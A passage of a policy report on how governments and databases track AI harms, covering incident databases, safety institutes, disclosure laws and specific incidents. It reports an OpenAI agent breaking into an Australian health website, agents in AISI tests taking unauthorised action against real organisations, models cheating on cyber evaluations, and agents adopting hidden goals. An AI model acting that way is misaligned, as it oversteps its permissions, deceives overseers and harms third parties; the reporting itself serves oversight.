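The AI Incident Database relies much more on people. Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide which ones describe a distinct event and group them. Its definition of an incident is wider than the OECD's because it includes alleged harms and near misses. Even so, when Mengesha and colleagues compared it with AIM, it held 1,460 incidents, less than a sixth as many. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Human editing produces cleaner entries, but coverage depends heavily on what a small group of people read. Atherton, who works on the database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects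 closer media scrutiny and that journalists report only a fraction of the harms people experience.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use both databases to count conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. AIM had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The unfiltered counts would have suggested a nearly tenfold rise. The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve were individual cases, and the others were safety tests and general reports. Far fewer entries had to be removed from this database, but they also needed checking by hand.

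Either way, the databases recorded a tiny part of what was happening. To estimate the rest, Mengesha and colleagues turned to figures that OpenAI had published in October 2025. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and OpenAI also reported how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues combined these rates with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots:

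| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | about 60% | about 33% |

By these estimates, chatbots gave more harmful responses in 2025 because people used them much more, even though each conversation was less likely to produce one. A count of incidents alone would have made it look as if chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

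The estimates are rough. They assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which may be badly wrong for the companion apps popular with teenagers. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% chance that use was rising while the rate of harm fell, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive. The calculation also depended on OpenAI choosing to publish its figures. Google, whose Gemini was the second most used chatbot, had released nothing comparable by May 2026.

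Public records can still reveal things that companies leave out of their own reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined AIM with the AI Incident Database and another edited collection. They used language models to screen AIM's entries for real harm and to merge duplicates. Of the 9,001 incidents left, which run up to September 2026, 6,129 came only from AIM. AIM's wide reach therefore adds many incidents that the other two collections lack, provided someone cleans the data first.

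Allmendinger and colleagues then compared 1,901 of the incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to American investors, as securities law requires. In half the cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. The filings covered that type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, for instance, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed no risk of that type in its filings.

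A risk missing from a company's filings doesn't show that the company broke the law, because the law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors. The incident records also over-represent large, English-speaking companies. But the comparison shows why someone other than the company should keep a record, since harms that cost the company nothing may not appear in its filings.

### A global observatory

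In July 2023, Mulgan and colleagues proposed a much broader body, the Global AI Observatory, with six functions. By late 2026, other bodies performed parts of most of those functions.

| Proposed function | Who did similar work by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A standard global database of incidents | AIM and the AI Incident Database, mainly from news |
| A registry of the AI systems with the largest effects | No worldwide body |
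| Shared data on spending, location and uses of AI | OECD.AI and Stanford's AI Index, in part |
| Working groups on effects in areas such as jobs, education and health | The International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel, in part |
| Policy options and model laws | OECD.AI, which collects existing policies |
| An annual report with forecasts for the next two or three years | The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, in part |

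Mulgan and colleagues called the observatory "a necessary condition for more serious regulation of AI", arguing that governments can't sensibly regulate what they don't understand. Taken literally, this claim has proved false. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, both without a global observatory. In November 2026 Australia announced an AI safety regulator after a single serious breach, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website. The weaker claim, that governments regulate better when they share reliable facts, remains plausible. But some of those facts may come only from the kind of process regulation that Casper and colleagues favour.

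The proposal is modelled on the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists assess published research and representatives of 195 states approve a summary line by line. Pouget and colleagues explain that this makes governments more willing to use the findings, but that a full cycle takes five to seven years. Mulgan and colleagues recognised that an AI body would have to work much faster, and suggested quick assessments drawing on thousands of scientists and citizens.

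The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews what advanced AI can do, what risks follow, and how well people can test for and reduce them. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. An interim version was ready six months later, and a second full edition came out in February 2026.

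Pouget and colleagues praised the interim version but noted that it left a lot out. It covered only general-purpose AI, not the face recognition and recommendation algorithms that already affected many people. It discussed risks but not benefits, and Ireland's representative complained that its tone was "excessively negative". Most of the countries involved were rich. The interim version used only published sources and had no way to include classified or proprietary data.

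The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider membership and remit. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and its 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. The panel assesses AI's opportunities as well as its risks. *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. The panel's preliminary report covered seven areas, and the UN scheduled its presentation to governments in Geneva for July 2026.

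In September the panel showed that it could also work quickly. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The panel concluded that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. It blamed neglected basic security practices, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief resembled an accident investigation more than a climate assessment, and readers can learn more about what went wrong from it than from AIM's total for the year.

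Pouget and colleagues argued in 2024 that no single body could do all this work. A body that includes every government is more legitimate but slower. If it covers every topic that matters to its members, its report may lose focus, and if it relies on peer-reviewed research, it misses the newest evidence. They therefore recommended two reports. Governments and scientists would together write a broad assessment under the UN every few years, following the climate panel's model. A separate group of independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI each year.

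There are now two bodies, but they don't divide the work that way. The UN panel's experts serve independently of governments, and they have already written about advanced AI, the subject that Pouget and colleagues wanted to leave to the other report. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other. The overlap may help the bodies avoid contradicting each other, but it makes them less able to check each other's conclusions independently. It is also unclear how far governments will feel bound by the UN panel's findings. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that scientists need freedom from political pressure to produce credible assessments, but governments use assessments that take account of political realities. He warns that institutions lose their authority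 when they fail to balance the two.

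## Institutes that test models, and laws that compel disclosure

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises government. Because its staff run the tests themselves, they can find a dangerous ability before anyone misuses it. Britain's AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, under voluntary agreements because it has no legal power to demand access to a model. AISI has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and also works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies often let it test a model before release, sometimes with the safeguards off so that testers can measure what the model can do, not just how often it refuses.

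AISI tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, help with dangerous chemistry and biology, or act without human control. It also tries to break the safeguards that companies add, and reports the weaknesses it finds so that the companies can fix them. It advises ministers and security agencies directly and publishes a selection of its results, leaving out the details of the most dangerous tasks.

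### Two years of tests

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together its tests of more than 30 AI systems for the first time. The main series looked like this:

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
| Software tasks of an hour or more (for a person) completed | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
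| Success in self-replication tests | 5% (2023) | 60% |
| Score on biology questions, compared with PhD holders | 40% lower (2022) | Up to 60% higher |

PhD holders scored only 38% on the biology questions, so even the best models, which scored 60% higher, got only about 61% right. A separate experiment came closer to measuring practical help. People without scientific training wrote instructions for a virus experiment, some with AI and some with only the internet. The odds of producing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher with AI (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9).

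AISI also found that safeguards were improving unevenly. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other, but AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. The self-replication tests used simplified tasks, and AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

AISI said that the results were not a forecast and might underestimate what models could do. In 2026 it showed that letting AI agents use more compute during a test changes both their measured ability and how fast the field appears to be moving. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make scores too high if nobody notices. The broad trend is very likely real, since it appears in several unrelated subjects, but the exact growth rates depend on how AISI ran the tests.

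### The simulated company networks

AISI's cyber results from 2025 were soon out of date. For a harder test, AISI builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can take them over. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry it out. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

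AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

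| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same with the released product, or that the models could defeat an alert security team. But the older model failed under similarly favourable conditions, so the models have improved.

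A monitor based on news, such as the OECD's AIM, would have missed this change until a criminal used such a model and a journalist reported it. AISI measured the change in a laboratory. On the day AISI published its results, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their resilience. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, but the public saw the results only about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model.

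### American, European and international counterparts

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The Commerce Department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and act as industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Like AISI, it can't compel a company to hand over a model. CAISI has focused its published evaluations particularly on Chinese models, whose weights can often be downloaded and tested without permission. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability.

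The EU AI Office is closer to a regulator and has the strongest powers of these bodies. It belongs to the European Commission and oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and the Commission can order access to a model to evaluate it and fine a company that refuses. The office has mostly published guidance, including a code of practice for developers. It has told the public less about what models can do than Britain's AISI, which has no such powers but publishes a series of test results.

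The institutes also work together through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare methods and run joint tests, which is useful because two institutes that run the same test differently can get different scores for the same model. In July 2026 they met in Seoul to continue setting out good practice. The network doesn't regulate anyone or give its members access to models.

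### What companies choose to share

When access is voluntary, the company controls the timing of disclosure. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The warning was valuable and came before release, but OpenAI's staff ran the preliminary tests and the company chose when to make the findings public.

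Tests before release won't cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, even though staff and automated agents may already be using it. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed among its gaps Britain's lack of statutory powers for access to models and controls on how companies use them internally.

Even when companies cooperate, testing gives incomplete information. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later. Until it does, nobody can tell from this test whether OpenAI is ahead.

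An institute that needs companies' goodwill might also be tempted to soften its findings. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being on a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The Trends Report deliberately avoided comparing named models or developers. But in September 2026 AISI published an unfavourable finding about a partner, OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The models AISI never gets to test are a larger concern than softened findings.

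### What the law requires

By December 2026, governments had tried or proposed several legal duties to disclose.

| Place | What companies must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Models above a compute threshold, and serious incidents | In force since August 2025; the Commission's powers to enforce began a year later |
| United States (federal) | Large training runs, security measures and safety test results | Order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
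| California | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| Australia | Incidents, alongside independent evaluation of models | Announced in November 2026; not yet law |
| UK | No general duty; a clause would allow inspection and testing | Before Parliament |

The EU's notification duty covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends, which makes it similar to the pilot that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed in 2023. Developers of these models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

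President Biden's 2023 executive order went further in one respect by requiring companies to give the federal government their safety test results. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Using an executive order let Biden impose the requirement quickly, but it also let President Trump revoke it on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules for regular reports.

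California's law gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries partly cover what testing before release misses, but they rely on the company's own assessments, and the state can't test the model itself.

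In Britain, no law yet gives AISI a right to access models. Smith interprets the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as providing inspection powers, but these would belong to the government and would not necessarily make AISI a regulator.

### The Australian breach

One incident shows how these arrangements work in practice. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that a minister tabled in parliament.

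| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
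| 23 September | The prime minister tells reporters |

No government monitor detected an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian public health website. OpenAI found it up to 54 days later, in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company took about four more weeks to tell anyone in Australia, and sent its email to an address for tips from the public. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was checking the facts and what information the agent had reached. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long". OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

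The Australian government caused some of the delay. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the officials responsible for national cyber security and AI. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, with an agreement to share research with AISI, but it did not learn from testing models what an agent inside an American company had done.

A reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay. If a 15-day deadline had run from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. No deadline could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed. To notice sooner, the company would have needed to watch its agents as they worked.

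The existing laws might not have applied. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and this one caused neither. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but nothing published about the breach clearly fits. The EU's definition of a serious incident likewise requires harm such as injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. An agent that breaks into a government server and reads some file names may meet none of these definitions. Monitors should want warnings like this, so near misses need their own reporting rule.

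The Australian government commissioned a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), asks the government to consider mandatory reporting of "misaligned behaviour", even when no one is injured. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) describes a regulator that could impose significant penalties. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation and notify the government of incidents quickly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks.

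These are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no reporting rule and sets no start date. The government expects to legislate in 2027. How much it learns from the next breach will depend on when the reporting period starts and whether an agent's unauthorised access counts as an incident even when no one is hurt.

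### Cost, confidentiality and security

Testing is expensive mainly because good tests become obsolete. Zero Energy took five months to build, and the first models to solve it did so every time, so it can no longer be used to compare stronger models. Running it costs only a few hundred dollars in model usage, but a government that wants a continuous series of results has to keep paying specialists to write harder tests. The reporting burden falls on a few very large developers, because the EU and California both set high compute thresholds. This answers most of the objection about cost, at least while dangerous models need that much compute.

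Governments can limit the risk that reports leak to competitors or criminals. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and AISI withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking results. Australia published its review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public can't judge whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

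The security objection became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when agents in AISI's own tests took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to imitate the conditions of a real attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this happened in ten of the 122 runs of one cyber challenge. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and AISI told the public a week later.

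AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October after making changes with the NCSC's support. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes these changes, which include tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. AISI disclosed its mistake much faster than OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach. That breach also happened during an internal evaluation, so leaving the tests to companies would not remove the danger. Still, a state that tests dangerous models takes on some of the risk it is trying to measure, and it needs someone independent to check its security.

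### After release

Even a perfect test only measures how a model behaves under chosen conditions. It can't show how many people use the model, what they use it for or how it affects them. For example, AISI's virus experiment shows that AI helps untrained people write better instructions, but not whether anyone outside the experiment is trying this or could carry out the work.

*Under the radar?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of evaluations, found that evaluators mostly test a model on its own, although people use it inside a product with different instructions, filters and sources of information. A chatbot that answers medical questions well in a test may do badly in a clinic where patients leave out some of their symptoms. Developers can also choose the tests that suit them. The institute concluded that evaluations are useful but can't by themselves establish that a model is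 safe, and that governments should combine them with other tools, including monitoring after release.

The medical chatbot shows how such monitoring would benefit from the linked data that Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop recommend. The developer knows which clinics pay for the model, the clinic knows how often patients use it, and a health regulator may know about injuries. With only the regulator's figures, officials couldn't tell whether ten injuries meant ten bad answers in a thousand or ten in a million. With all three sets of data, they could work out the rate, see whether a new version of the model had changed it, and compare clinics that use the chatbot with similar clinics that don't. Only that comparison would provide much evidence about cause, but it is also the hardest step because clinics that adopt AI early probably differ in other ways.

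Some work on how AI is used has started. AISI has analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to find out what tasks the agents perform. The Trends Report also found that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, which testing models could not have shown. But a survey can't link people's conversations with AI to what happened to them afterwards. Companies hold the conversations, while public services hold records of many of the outcomes, and connecting the two raises privacy problems that laboratory testing does not. The laws on frontier models concentrate on dangerous models and serious accidents, and none of them sets up regular statistics on how people use AI.
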